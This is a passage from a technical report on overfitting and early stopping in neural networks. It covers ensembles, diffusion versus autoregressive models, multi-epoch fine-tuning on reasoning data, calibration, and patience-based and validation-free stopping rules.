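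| Method | Validation loss | Probability of next token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size | 3.75 | 2.4% |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 3.2% |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | 3.8% |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 4.2% |

The last three losses are extrapolated from fitted curves. By these estimates, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the last row. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

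The best settings for an ensemble used about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay as the best settings for a single model, so each member fitted the training text more closely than would be best if it were used alone. Stopping each member at its own lowest validation loss would probably have made the ensemble worse.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can be trained to gain much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained a new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way and 3.32 for the full ensemble.

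The lower losses also came with better benchmark results. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger regularization by 9% on average. However, when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, stronger weight decay didn't help, while repeating the data and ensembling did.

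### Benchmark scores after validation loss turns

Kim and colleagues compared training methods and found that lower validation loss was associated with better benchmark scores. Within one long run, the two don't always improve together. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked both over many epochs of training on limited text.

They compared two types of language model. An autoregressive model, the usual type, predicts each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model, the text counterpart of the image diffusion models discussed earlier, learns to fill in tokens hidden at random in a text. In the main experiments, models with 1 billion parameters processed 96 billion tokens in total. The number of unique tokens ranged from 96 billion (one epoch) down to 0.5 billion (192 epochs).

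Autoregressive models overfitted much sooner than diffusion models. When trained for 96 epochs on 1 billion unique tokens, autoregressive models got worse as their size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while diffusion models kept improving. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 480 epochs on 1 billion tokens, answered 56% of the questions correctly on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and 33% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. The autoregressive model scored 41% and 29%. Both tests offer four options, so guessing gives 25%, and even the better MMLU score reflects only modest knowledge.

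Hiding different tokens in each epoch creates many prediction tasks from one text, which probably explains part of the diffusion model's advantage. Hiding 10% of the input tokens and applying dropout each helped the autoregressive model, but neither was enough for it to match the diffusion model. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training computation to reach their best performance.

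Diffusion models also eventually overfit. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, their validation loss started rising later when there was more unique text and earlier when the model was larger, as with autoregressive models.

The clearest case of answers improving while loss rises is an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Ni and colleagues mark the point where its validation loss starts to rise on a plot, but don't state the epoch. Chai and Xiong's fitted curve would put it at five or six epochs, though their training setup was different. After that point, the loss on correct answers to benchmark questions rose, but the loss on wrong answers rose more, and the average difference between them kept growing until the end of training.

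### Why a higher loss can mean a better answer

In many benchmarks of this kind, the software computes the model's loss on the text of each option and picks the option with the lowest loss, instead of having the model write an answer. Only the differences in loss between options affect the score. Suppose a test has two questions, each with one right and one wrong option, and the model has the following losses at three checkpoints.

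| Checkpoint | Question A: right / wrong | Question B: right / wrong | Average loss on right options | Average difference | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| Middle | 2.4 / 3.0 | 2.9 / 3.1 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 2 of 2 |
| Late | 3.0 / 4.4 | 3.4 / 3.3 | 3.20 | 0.65 | 1 of 2 |

Between the early and middle checkpoints, the loss rises on both right options but rises more on the wrong ones, and the answer to question B becomes correct. This can happen because the options share the total probability with every other possible text. A model that assigns too much probability to phrases from its training data has less left for all the options, but it may still rank the right option above the wrong ones.

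Here the loss can rise even on questions the model answers correctly, whereas in the overconfident classifiers discussed earlier, the rise came from wrong answers.

At the late checkpoint, the average difference grows from 0.40 to 0.65 because question A has become very easy, even though the answer to question B is wrong again. This is why the average difference is weaker evidence than the accuracy. Ni and colleagues report that both rise, so their main finding doesn't depend on the average alone.

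Their explanation is less certain for tasks in which a model writes its own answer. They suggest that overconfidence does little harm if it mostly affects unimportant tokens. Two larger runs are consistent with this. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code. The autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise early, but its scores on programming tests typically didn't fall until later.

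Benchmark scores do eventually fall, as in Ni and colleagues' setting with 0.5 billion unique tokens and 192 epochs. They say this usually happens long after validation loss starts to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues saw scores start to drop after only about four epochs, but they were comparing models that processed the same total number of tokens. Their result means that repeated text had become less useful than fresh text, which can happen while each further epoch still improves the model.

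Validation loss can also rank training data wrongly. When Ni and colleagues trained language models on web text of low, medium and high quality, the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, although benchmark scores rose with text quality. The validation text came from another web collection, so part of the mismatch may reflect differences in style between it and the training text.

### Steps in the loss curve during fine-tuning

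Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often for several epochs. Its learning curves have surprised some experienced practitioners. In the fast.ai article *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) described a model they had trained for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. Its training loss fell in steps, from about 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 at the end of the second, and changed little during the second and third epochs.

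A sudden drop in training loss at the start of an epoch first looked like a bug, but developers using different software had seen the same pattern. Memorization explains it. During the first epoch, every example is new, so the training loss behaves like a test loss. When the second epoch starts, the model has already trained once on every example, so the loss drops immediately. Drawing examples at random with replacement would smooth out the drops without preventing the memorization.

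Howard and Whitaker tested this explanation by training for two epochs with the examples in the same order. In each epoch, the learning rate rose quickly and then fell slowly. During the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on examples that had first appeared when the learning rate was high. It rose again near the end, on examples that had first appeared when the learning rate was low. A general improvement in answering science questions would not depend on when an example had first appeared.

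Validation loss rose during the plunge and later came down. In another run, it jumped in the third and final epoch, but the competition score, which rewards ranking the right answer among the top three, kept improving. Howard and Whitaker concluded that a rising validation loss need not matter if only the ranking of the answers counts.

The first stage of fine-tuning InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used answers written by people. Validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but OpenAI trained for 16 epochs because further training improved both the ratings people gave to InstructGPT's answers and the scores from a model trained to predict such ratings.

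### Many epochs on small reasoning sets

More recent studies have examined models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on chains of reasoning written by stronger models. Every run in the table below made 51,200 updates, each on one example, so runs with fewer unique examples trained for more epochs. The scores are average accuracies on two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

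| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did far better with eight epochs on an eighth of the data than with one epoch on all of it. For Olmo3-7B, training loss approached zero and validation loss rose substantially as the number of epochs grew, while accuracy improved and then levelled off. The smallest model's accuracy fell to less than half its peak by 128 epochs. That drop could come from too much repetition, having only 400 different examples, or both, because the two changed together.

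Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training examples correctly. This works for Olmo3-7B. Qwen3-4B performed best when it predicted 96% of the tokens correctly and was clearly worse by the time it reached 100%, so waiting for complete memorization can mean stopping too late.

Much of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B finished only 31% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch on the full data, compared with 99% after 16 epochs on the smaller set. The share of finished answers that were correct barely changed, from 43% to 41%. Repetition may still have improved the reasoning, since the answers that the one-epoch model finished were probably to easier questions. But the headline accuracies aren't enough to distinguish better reasoning from learning when to stop.

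Another experiment suggests that the model learned a way of working more than a set of facts. Kopiczko and colleagues trained it on chains of reasoning that ended in wrong answers. It performed about as well as when the answers were correct, and sometimes better.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar benefit in a 14-billion-parameter model. They compared eight epochs on about 2,500 mathematics examples with one epoch on about 20,000, keeping the batch size and number of updates the same. On a mathematics competition, the model scored 61.7% after eight epochs and 48.0% after one. On GPQA, it scored 59.9% and 46.8%. One epoch was slightly better on one of two truthfulness tests. Eight epochs on all 20,000 examples, with larger batches, gave the best results on most tests, so more data still helped when it was also repeated.

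They then looked for the point where repetition becomes harmful. With 16 epochs and a learning rate that fell towards the end, results mostly stayed stable or improved. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. With twice that learning rate, scores fell broadly, including in mathematics. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk of damage.

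Fine-tuning on long reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. The effect was much smaller when the training examples left out the reasoning, and Ren and colleagues attribute it to learned reasoning habits, such as generating justifications for an answer. Their comparison doesn't show that repetition caused the effect.

### Calibration and memorized text

Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition caused no extra loss of general knowledge. Many epochs on 200 examples lowered MMLU scores less than the same number of updates on new examples. The drawbacks of repetition are easier to see in the models' confidence.

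In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that late training or fine-tuning added little accuracy but substantially increased calibration error, both in image classifiers and in language models answering multiple-choice questions. As a remedy, they propose using the uncertainty of an early checkpoint to restrain later training.

The change can be uneven and go in either direction. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed language models through ten epochs of fine-tuning and found that the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, fell by up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next. The ratio also improved in many comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning. Temperature scaling generally can't repair a poor ranking of answers by confidence.

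*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7% and the mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose by 13.1%. The comparison covers all of instruction tuning, so it can't show how much of the mismatch came from repeated examples.

Memorization can also narrow the range of solutions to which a model assigns high probability. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models whose test perplexity rose markedly while their test accuracy held. These models tended to reproduce reasoning from the training data and gave low probability to other valid solutions. Accuracy based on one final answer may not reflect this change.

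Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest that the narrowing depends on the model. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of several attempts was correct. Between 16 and 32 epochs, the share of solved problems rose from 68.5% to 73.7% for Olmo3-7B but fell from 70.9% to 61.6% for Qwen3-8B, although both models' average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

By 32 epochs, all three models predicted essentially every token correctly in a sample of their training responses. Given the original prompt, such a model can reproduce long stretches of the response word for word if it always picks the most likely token. This may do little harm when the response is reasoning written by another model. But if the training examples contain private messages or medical notes, the fine-tuned model could reveal them, even if every benchmark score has improved.

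## Stopping rules and patience

In fine-tuning experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, three models trained on the same data did best after 8, 16 and 32 epochs, so no single number chosen in advance would have suited all three. Early stopping sets the number during the run. It ends training when validation loss has stopped improving and goes back to an earlier checkpoint. But a rise in validation loss may be temporary or the start of lasting overfitting, and the curve up to that point rarely shows which.

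### The patience algorithm

The most common rule has two settings: the patience p and the minimum improvement δ. At the start, the best loss is infinite and a counter stands at zero. The software then repeats these steps:

1. Train until the next evaluation and compute the validation loss.
2. If the loss is below the best loss minus δ, record it as the new best, save a copy of the weights and set the counter back to zero.
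3. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached p, or training has reached its maximum length, stop.
5. After stopping, load the saved weights.

Some libraries count down from the patience value. PyKEEN, a library for learning from databases of linked facts, subtracts one after each evaluation without improvement and stops training when the count reaches zero.

In the CIFAR-10 run at the beginning of this report, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4 and almost as low at epoch 6. With δ = 0, a patience of 1 stops training at epoch 5, a patience of 3 at epoch 7 and a patience of 5 at epoch 9. All three return the weights from epoch 4, so here the extra patience only makes training longer.

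The formal definition in *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) does not count a tie as an improvement. Ties are rare when the rule monitors a loss but common when it monitors accuracy on a small validation set. With 100 validation examples, accuracy can take only 101 values, so a network that is still slowly improving may repeat the same value until the patience runs out.

The minimum improvement δ prevents tiny gains from prolonging the run, but it can also change which checkpoint the rule returns. With δ = 0.08 in the CIFAR-10 run, the drop from 0.849 at epoch 3 to 0.772 at epoch 4 is too small to count. No later epoch gets below the required 0.769, so the algorithm above returns epoch 3, whose loss is 10% higher than the minimum. Software can avoid this by saving the weights at every new minimum and using δ only to decide when to reset the patience counter.

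A sensible δ also depends on the units of the loss. If a model predicts lengths, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the squared error by 10,000, so a fixed δ becomes 10,000 times less strict. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a study of cloud cover, avoids this problem by setting δ to a fixed fraction of the validation loss after 50 training iterations.

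### Library defaults

Software libraries have very different default settings for early stopping. The table compares the defaults in Keras (*EarlyStopping*), Hugging Face's software, which is widely used for language models, and the R package kindling (*early_stop*, 2026).

| Library | Patience | Minimum improvement | Goes back to the best weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 0 | Through a separate setting that the rule relies on |
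| kindling | 5 | 0.0001 | Yes |

The Keras defaults for early stopping are a poor choice for most purposes. The default patience of 0 ends training at the first epoch without improvement, however small the setback. Keras then keeps the weights from that epoch instead of restoring those from the best one.

People who notice that training stops too soon often raise the patience. If the software keeps the last weights instead of restoring the best ones, this can make the final network worse, because training continues for p more evaluations after the best one. In the CIFAR-10 run, the validation loss of the last weights is 5% above the minimum with a patience of 1, 12% with a patience of 3, and 46% with a patience of 5. The log looks the same whether or not the software restores the best weights, and readers of a paper that includes only "we used early stopping with patience 5" can't tell which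 weights were tested.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, training can stop late if the software saves checkpoints and evaluates the model at different intervals.

Knowing why a run ended also helps. PyTorch Lightning's *Early Stopping* guide describes a record of the stopping reason, which distinguishes runs stopped by the patience limit from runs that finished normally. If a run reaches its maximum length and the best checkpoint is among the last few, the stopping rule had no effect and the network might have improved with more training.

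### Patience counts evaluations

Patience is often given in epochs, but many libraries count evaluations. In an example from PyTorch Lightning, a run with a patience of 3 computes validation loss every 10 epochs. The first evaluation comes after epoch 10 and the next three after epochs 20, 30 and 40, so training lasts at least 40 epochs. With an evaluation after every epoch, the same patience could end the run after 4 epochs.

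The size of the data set matters even with one evaluation per epoch. In the CIFAR-10 run, an epoch had 352 updates, so a patience of 5 would allow 1,760 updates without improvement. With a tenth of the images, an epoch would have 36 updates and the same patience would allow only 180. If an experiment compares training on 10% and 100% of a data set with the same patience in epochs, the network trained on 10% has far fewer updates to get past a bump, so some of the difference in results may come from the stopping rule.

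More frequent evaluation also leaves less progress between evaluations, so noise has a larger effect on each comparison. If training lowers the loss by 0.01 per epoch and random fluctuations are about 0.005, most epochs reach a new lowest loss. With ten evaluations per epoch, the expected progress between two evaluations is only 0.001, so chance mostly determines which of two neighbouring values is lower.

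Suppose the validation loss has reached a plateau, where it fluctuates independently around a constant level. Each of k + p successive values is then equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that none of the last p beats the best of the first k is k/(k + p). After 20 evaluations, there is an 80% chance that the next 5 set no new record and a 50% chance that the next 20 set none. Real validation losses aren't independent from one evaluation to the next, but the formula illustrates why old records become hard to beat, since the best value so far was partly luck.

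The usual remedy is a longer patience, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) describes as slower but more robust to oscillations. Another option is to smooth the validation curve before applying the rule, although the evidence below suggests this helps little.

### When more patience changes the winner

In the CIFAR-10 run, every patience setting returned the model from the same epoch. *Keeping Deep Learning Models in Check* (Li, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2024) shows a validation curve on which the choice matters. With a patience of 20 epochs, training stops at epoch 70 and returns the model from epoch 50. With a patience of 40, it continues to epoch 140 and returns the model from epoch 100, which has a lower loss. Someone who used the shorter patience would see no sign that further training would lower the loss.

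Li and colleagues collected 40 training histories from published research and tested early stopping with patience values from 5 to 115 epochs. With a patience of 20, early stopping found the best epoch of the full history in less than half of the cases. It found the best epoch in about 85% of cases with a patience between 40 and 45, and almost always with a patience above 80. Average validation accuracy rose much less, from 40% with a patience of 20 to 43% with a patience of 80. Many of the missed epochs were therefore only slightly better than the ones the rule returned.

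These figures do not transfer directly to other work. Most of the histories were only about 200 epochs long, so a patience of 80 epochs is 40% of the run. Also, 24 of the 40 histories came from a single paper on networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images, and these networks overfit unusually strongly.

Smoothing the curve with a ten-epoch moving average brought no clear improvement. Li and colleagues did better with a classifier trained to recognize overfitting from the shape of validation curves. With a window of 20 epochs, it found the best epoch in 78% of the histories. It stopped a median of 31 epochs after the best one, compared with 20 for ordinary early stopping with a patience of 20, so part of the gain came from waiting longer. With the window and patience both set to 40, the two methods had equal average accuracy, but the classifier stopped sooner, a median of 27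 epochs after the best one instead of 40.

### Rules based on the size and direction of the rise

The patience counter goes up by one whether the loss has risen by 0.1% or by 50%. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) compares three families of stopping rules, two of which depend on the size of the rise.

**Generalization loss (GL)** is the percentage by which the current validation loss exceeds the lowest so far:

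GL(t) = 100 × (validation loss at t / lowest validation loss up to t − 1)

The rule GL₅ stops training as soon as GL exceeds 5. In the CIFAR-10 run, GL is 5.4 at epoch 5, so GL₅ would stop there, just before the loss came back down.

**The quotient of generalization loss and progress (PQ)** tolerates a larger rise while training loss is still falling fast, on the theory that the network may yet repair the damage. Prechelt divides training into strips of k epochs, usually five, and defines progress as

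P(t) = 1000 × (average training loss in the strip / lowest training loss in the strip − 1)

The rule stops at the end of the first strip in which GL/P exceeds a threshold, between 0.5 and 3 in the experiments.

**Successive rises (UP)** counts rises in validation loss, whatever their size. UP₃ stops training when the loss has risen over three strips in a row, each compared with the end of the previous strip. Patience instead compares the loss with the best value so far, so a dip that doesn't reach a new minimum resets the UP count but not the patience counter. With strips of one epoch, UP₃ would end the CIFAR-10 run at epoch 9, whereas a patience of 3 ends it at epoch 7. Prechelt points out that UP suits pruning, where removing weights during training can keep the loss above an earlier minimum for a long time.

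None of these rules is guaranteed to stop a run, so Prechelt also stopped training after 3,000 epochs or when progress fell below 0.1. In every case, the result is the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

The PQ family assumes that overfitting seldom begins while training loss is still falling quickly, an assumption that often fails for modern networks. In the last five epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, training loss fell from 0.532 to 0.160, which gives a progress of 1,026. GL at the end was 45.9, so the quotient is about 0.045, less than a tenth of the strictest threshold. PQ would not have stopped training, even though validation loss had risen by almost half. P measures relative progress, so it stays high as long as training loss keeps shrinking by a large factor, which can continue for a long time if the network can fit its training set perfectly.

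### What slower rules gained in Prechelt's experiments

Prechelt tested 14 rules from the three families on 12 tasks, including diagnosing diabetes, recognizing soybean diseases and identifying types of glass. The data sets had between 214 and 7,200 examples. He split each data set in three different ways and trained 12 small networks three times on every split, for a total of 1,296 runs. He applied all 14 rules to the same runs, which removed much of the chance variation from the comparison.

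The table shows six of the rules. Training time and test error are relative to GL₂, and the third column gives the amount of training after the checkpoint that the rule returned.

| Rule | Training time | Extra training | Test error | Runs matching the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 28% | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 51% | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 60% | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 116% | 0.991 | 77% |
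| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 214% | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 182% | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest rules had about 4% lower test error than the fastest rule and took about four times as much training. Differences between the families of rules were small compared with the effect of waiting longer.

In the last column, a rule "matched the best result" if it found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 rules found in that run. A much longer run might have found a lower one, so 80% may overstate the chance of finding the true minimum. The column also doesn't show how much worse the error was when a rule missed the best result. GL₂ matched the best result more often than UP₄, but its average test error was slightly higher.

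*Early Stopping*, Prechelt's version for practitioners, turns these results into advice. Fast rules are good enough unless a gain of about 4% is worth four times the computation. Someone who plans several runs and will keep the best should use GL, since it offers the highest chance of a top result for the computation used. For a single run, UP gives better average quality, unless the network hardly overfits, in which case PQ is the better choice.

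GL did very badly on one task, predicting a building's energy use. One of the three data splits for that task was chronological, so the validation examples came from a different period than the training examples. Slower versions of UP and PQ worked well on the same split.

The study's best-known curve, from the glass data, shows why waiting can help. Validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. Four of them were lower than any earlier point. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after epoch 45 took about seven times as long and lowered validation error by 1.1%.

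Prechelt expected the same 1.1% gain on new data, which is probably too optimistic. The glass data set has only 214 examples, about 53 of them for validation. On such a small validation set, the lowest of 16 minima is partly due to luck, as are new lows on a plateau.

The results may also depend on the training method. Li and colleagues trained the same 12 network shapes on the same 36 splits for 1,000 epochs each, but used plain stochastic gradient descent where Prechelt had used RPROP, which adapts the step size of each weight. Of the 419 runs that Li and colleagues could classify by eye, only 44 showed overfitting. In the other 375, a stopping rule could save time but had little overfitting to prevent. The two studies also differed in the hidden units and, for classification tasks, the loss, so the training method may not be the only reason so few runs overfit.

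### Stopping before the learning rate falls

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which can interfere with a stopping rule. With a high learning rate, random batches push the weights back and forth around a good solution, so the loss levels off even though the network has more to learn. When the learning rate drops, the steps become small enough for the weights to settle, and the loss often falls sharply within an epoch or two.

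Suppose validation loss levels off at epoch 60 and the schedule lowers the learning rate at epoch 100. A patience of 20 will probably end training between epochs 80 and 100. The learning curve will look as if the network had finished learning, even though validation loss was due to fall again a few epochs later, after the learning rate dropped.

The best epoch can come right after a drop in the learning rate. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports experiments on making CIFAR-10 classifiers resistant to deliberately altered images. Validation accuracy on such images peaked at epoch 101 when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and at epoch 51 when it dropped at epoch 50. Accuracy soon declined after the peak, so an evaluation every five or ten epochs could easily have missed it.

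Early stopping can also interrupt a smooth learning-rate schedule, which is harder to notice. Many runs use a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate from its peak to about zero at the planned end. If early stopping ends such a run at 60% of its planned length, the learning rate is still at 35% of its peak. A run planned for that shorter length would have finished with a rate near zero and probably a lower loss.

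A learning rate schedule can also make early stopping unnecessary. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) compares six schedules for linear regression. The best stopping time varied substantially, and early stopping helped under most schedules. The exception was a schedule that multiplied the learning rate by 0.9825 at every step. The formulas for gradient flow explain this, because in them the model's progress depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. Under this schedule, the sum can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9825), or about 57, times the initial rate. However long the run lasts, the model gets no further than it would in about 57 steps at the initial rate, which in this case was too little to overfit.

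If the learning-rate schedule is fixed in advance, the simplest way to keep a stopping rule from ending training too soon is to switch it on only after the last drop. Keras has a setting that delays monitoring until a chosen epoch. It is intended for warm-up periods at the start of training but can be used for this too.

Other schedules lower the learning rate only when validation results stop improving. Early stopping needs a longer patience than the schedule's own patience setting, or training will end before the lower rate can help. *Use of static surrogates in hyperparameter optimization* (2021) describes a way to combine the two. If validation accuracy hasn't improved for 25 epochs, the software divides the learning rate by 10, and it ends training only once the rate has fallen below a tiny minimum.

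*Statistically Significant Stopping of Neural Network Training* (2021) replaces patience with a statistical test of whether the network is still learning. When the test finds no more learning, the software divides the learning rate by 10 and trains for a set number of epochs before testing again, to give the network time to respond. The results were mixed. A standard schedule with fixed drops did better in the end for one of two image networks, and a schedule that raises and lowers the rate did slightly better for both.

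### What a validation set costs

The network can't learn from the examples in the validation set. In the mid-1990s, Amari, Murata and colleagues calculated in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* whether early stopping is worth losing these examples for training when data are plentiful. They assumed that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly and that the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights m.

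When a network with m weights is trained fully on all n examples, its expected cross-entropy on new data exceeds the lowest possible value by about m/(2n). If an oracle stopped every run at the best moment, the excess would be (m − ½)/(2n). Perfect stopping therefore reduces the excess by about 1/(4n), the same as removing half a weight from the network.

Geometry explains why the gain is so small. Near the end of training, the weights move in a nearly straight line towards the solution that fits the training data best. The true weights lie a short distance from that solution, in a random direction. Stopping early helps only if the line passes closer to the true weights before reaching that solution. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the closest point on the line is very near its end. Half the time, the weights approach from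 the side opposite the true weights, so the end of the line is the closest point and stopping early doesn't help.

Real stopping rules also have to give up some data. If a share h of the examples goes into the validation set, the excess loss becomes

(2m − 1) / (4(1 − h)n) + 1 / (4hn)

The first term grows with h because the network has less data to train on, while the second shrinks because a larger validation set gives a better stopping point. The best share to hold out is 1/(1 + √(2m − 1)), or roughly 1/√(2m), which is about 7% for a network with 100 weights. Holding out that share makes the excess loss 14% higher than with full training on all the data, and holding out 20% makes it 27% higher.

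Simulations with a network of 108 weights agreed with the theory when there were more than about 30 examples per weight. With fewer, early stopping improved the results considerably. Most modern networks have far fewer examples per weight, and the network that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels had only about 0.03. So Amari and colleagues' result doesn't count against early stopping in such networks, and their formula for the best split has no clear basis there either. The formula's general lesson, that a small validation set is often enough to choose a stopping point, may hold more widely.

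To train on the held-out data too, one can use early stopping only to find a good training time, then add the validation examples to the training set and retrain from scratch. Prechelt recommends this for practical applications. Retraining at least doubles the work, and the right training time may change with the amount of data. In the image diffusion models described earlier, the time at which memorization began grew in proportion to the number of images.

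### Rules that need no validation set

Another way to train on all the data is to look for signs of overfitting in the training process itself. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017) do this with the gradient in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*. The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is an average over training examples, so it has random sampling error. Once the slope is no larger than its typical error, it may reflect only which examples happened to be in the training set.

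Let gₖ be the slope for weight k, averaged over M examples, and let vₖ be its variance from one example to another. The random error of gₖ then has variance vₖ/M. If the true slope were zero, M gₖ²/vₖ would be 1 on average. The rule is to stop when the mean of this ratio over all the weights falls below 1:

(1/D) Σₖ M gₖ²/vₖ < 1

where D is the number of weights. When training uses random batches, M is the batch size. Computing the variances adds about 25% to the cost of calculating the gradients.

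The gradient rule worked best when data were scarce. Mahsereci and colleagues had 200 examples for training a classifier of breast cancer cells. When they held out 60 for validation, the validation loss fell throughout the run, so it gave no stopping point. The gradient rule let them train on all 200. It stopped training somewhat too soon, but the test loss was still lower than the classifier trained on 140 examples ever reached.

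With plenty of data, the advantage shrank. On handwritten digits, with a validation set of 10,000 images, the gradient rule matched or beat the validation rule in three runs with random batches. When every step used the whole training set, the gradient rule stopped too soon, and its test loss was 0.120, compared with 0.091 for the validation rule.

In a third test, on classifying company web pages by industry, the networks never properly overfitted. The gradient rule stopped them slightly too soon but still beat the validation rule, because it had 25% more training data. The extra data is a fair reason to prefer the gradient rule in practice, but the result isn't evidence that the gradient identifies the best moment to stop. Training on all the data for a fixed number of steps might have done even better. Mahsereci and colleagues explain that their rule assumes the weights pass a better point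 on the way to fitting the training data. If the weights don't pass such a point, stopping early is a mistake whichever rule is used.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes a more recent rule, Label Wave, for data with many wrong labels. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next. This count falls while the network learns general patterns. It rises when the network starts to fit the wrong labels, because predictions then become unstable even for correctly labelled examples. Label Wave averages the count over several epochs and returns the checkpoint at the average's first minimum. It still needs a patience setting to decide when a minimum is real.

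On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, a standard network reached 81.6% test accuracy with Label Wave. With an ordinary validation set, it reached 80.3% when 5% of the data were held out and 77.4% when 30% were. Most of that drop must come from having less training data. To separate this effect from how well each method chooses a checkpoint, Yuan and colleagues also gave both methods subsets of the same size. They found that changes in predictions identified good checkpoints more precisely than accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels.

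Label Wave came within one percentage point of the best test accuracy in the run across a range of data sets, networks and noise levels. But it returns the first minimum, so it would miss a later, better one if test error fell again. There is also no reason to expect a similar signal when the labels are clean and test loss rises because of overconfidence, since growing logits do not change any predictions.

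Training can also stop earlier on some examples than on others. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) applies patience to each example separately and drops an example from training when its patience runs out. With a patience of 1, this saved 67% of the computation and reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. With a patience of 30, it saved 44% and reached 94.9%. The method is meant to save computation, and every setting slightly lowered accuracy.

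### Where early stopping has become rare

Early stopping is now rare in the pretraining of large language models, because test loss usually does not rise during a single pass over the text. Developers choose the length of the run in advance from their computing budget and fit the learning-rate schedule to that length. Ending the run sooner would skip the last part of the schedule, where much of the improvement happens.

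There is also little need for early stopping in image classification with clean labels and a decaying learning rate, at least when only accuracy matters, because accuracy usually holds steady or improves until the end of training. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* describes early stopping as useful mostly for small data sets. It remains common for tables of measurements and medical records, for fine-tuning, and for data with many wrong labels. It also saves a lot of computation in searches over hundreds of settings, because unpromising runs can be ended early.

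Early stopping doesn't always help, even on small data sets. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) compares methods that predict when a patient will die and from which cause. The benchmark turns early stopping off by default to keep the comparison fair. On a set of breast cancer records, early stopping generally led to worse predictions than training for a fixed 300 epochs. The effect was larger for one of the two neural networks, while the other improved slightly on one measure.

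When a full run is feasible, a simple alternative is to train for the planned length, save a checkpoint after every epoch and choose among them afterwards. Apicella and colleagues point out that this is the limiting case of early stopping, with a patience as long as the run. It can't miss a late improvement within the planned length, and it lets researchers change their minds about what to monitor without retraining.

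## Which checkpoint gets reported

Every training run requires deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. A quantity can be good for choosing among checkpoints but bad for deciding when to stop. People tend to treat the two decisions as one because patience-based early stopping uses a single quantity for both, usually the validation loss.

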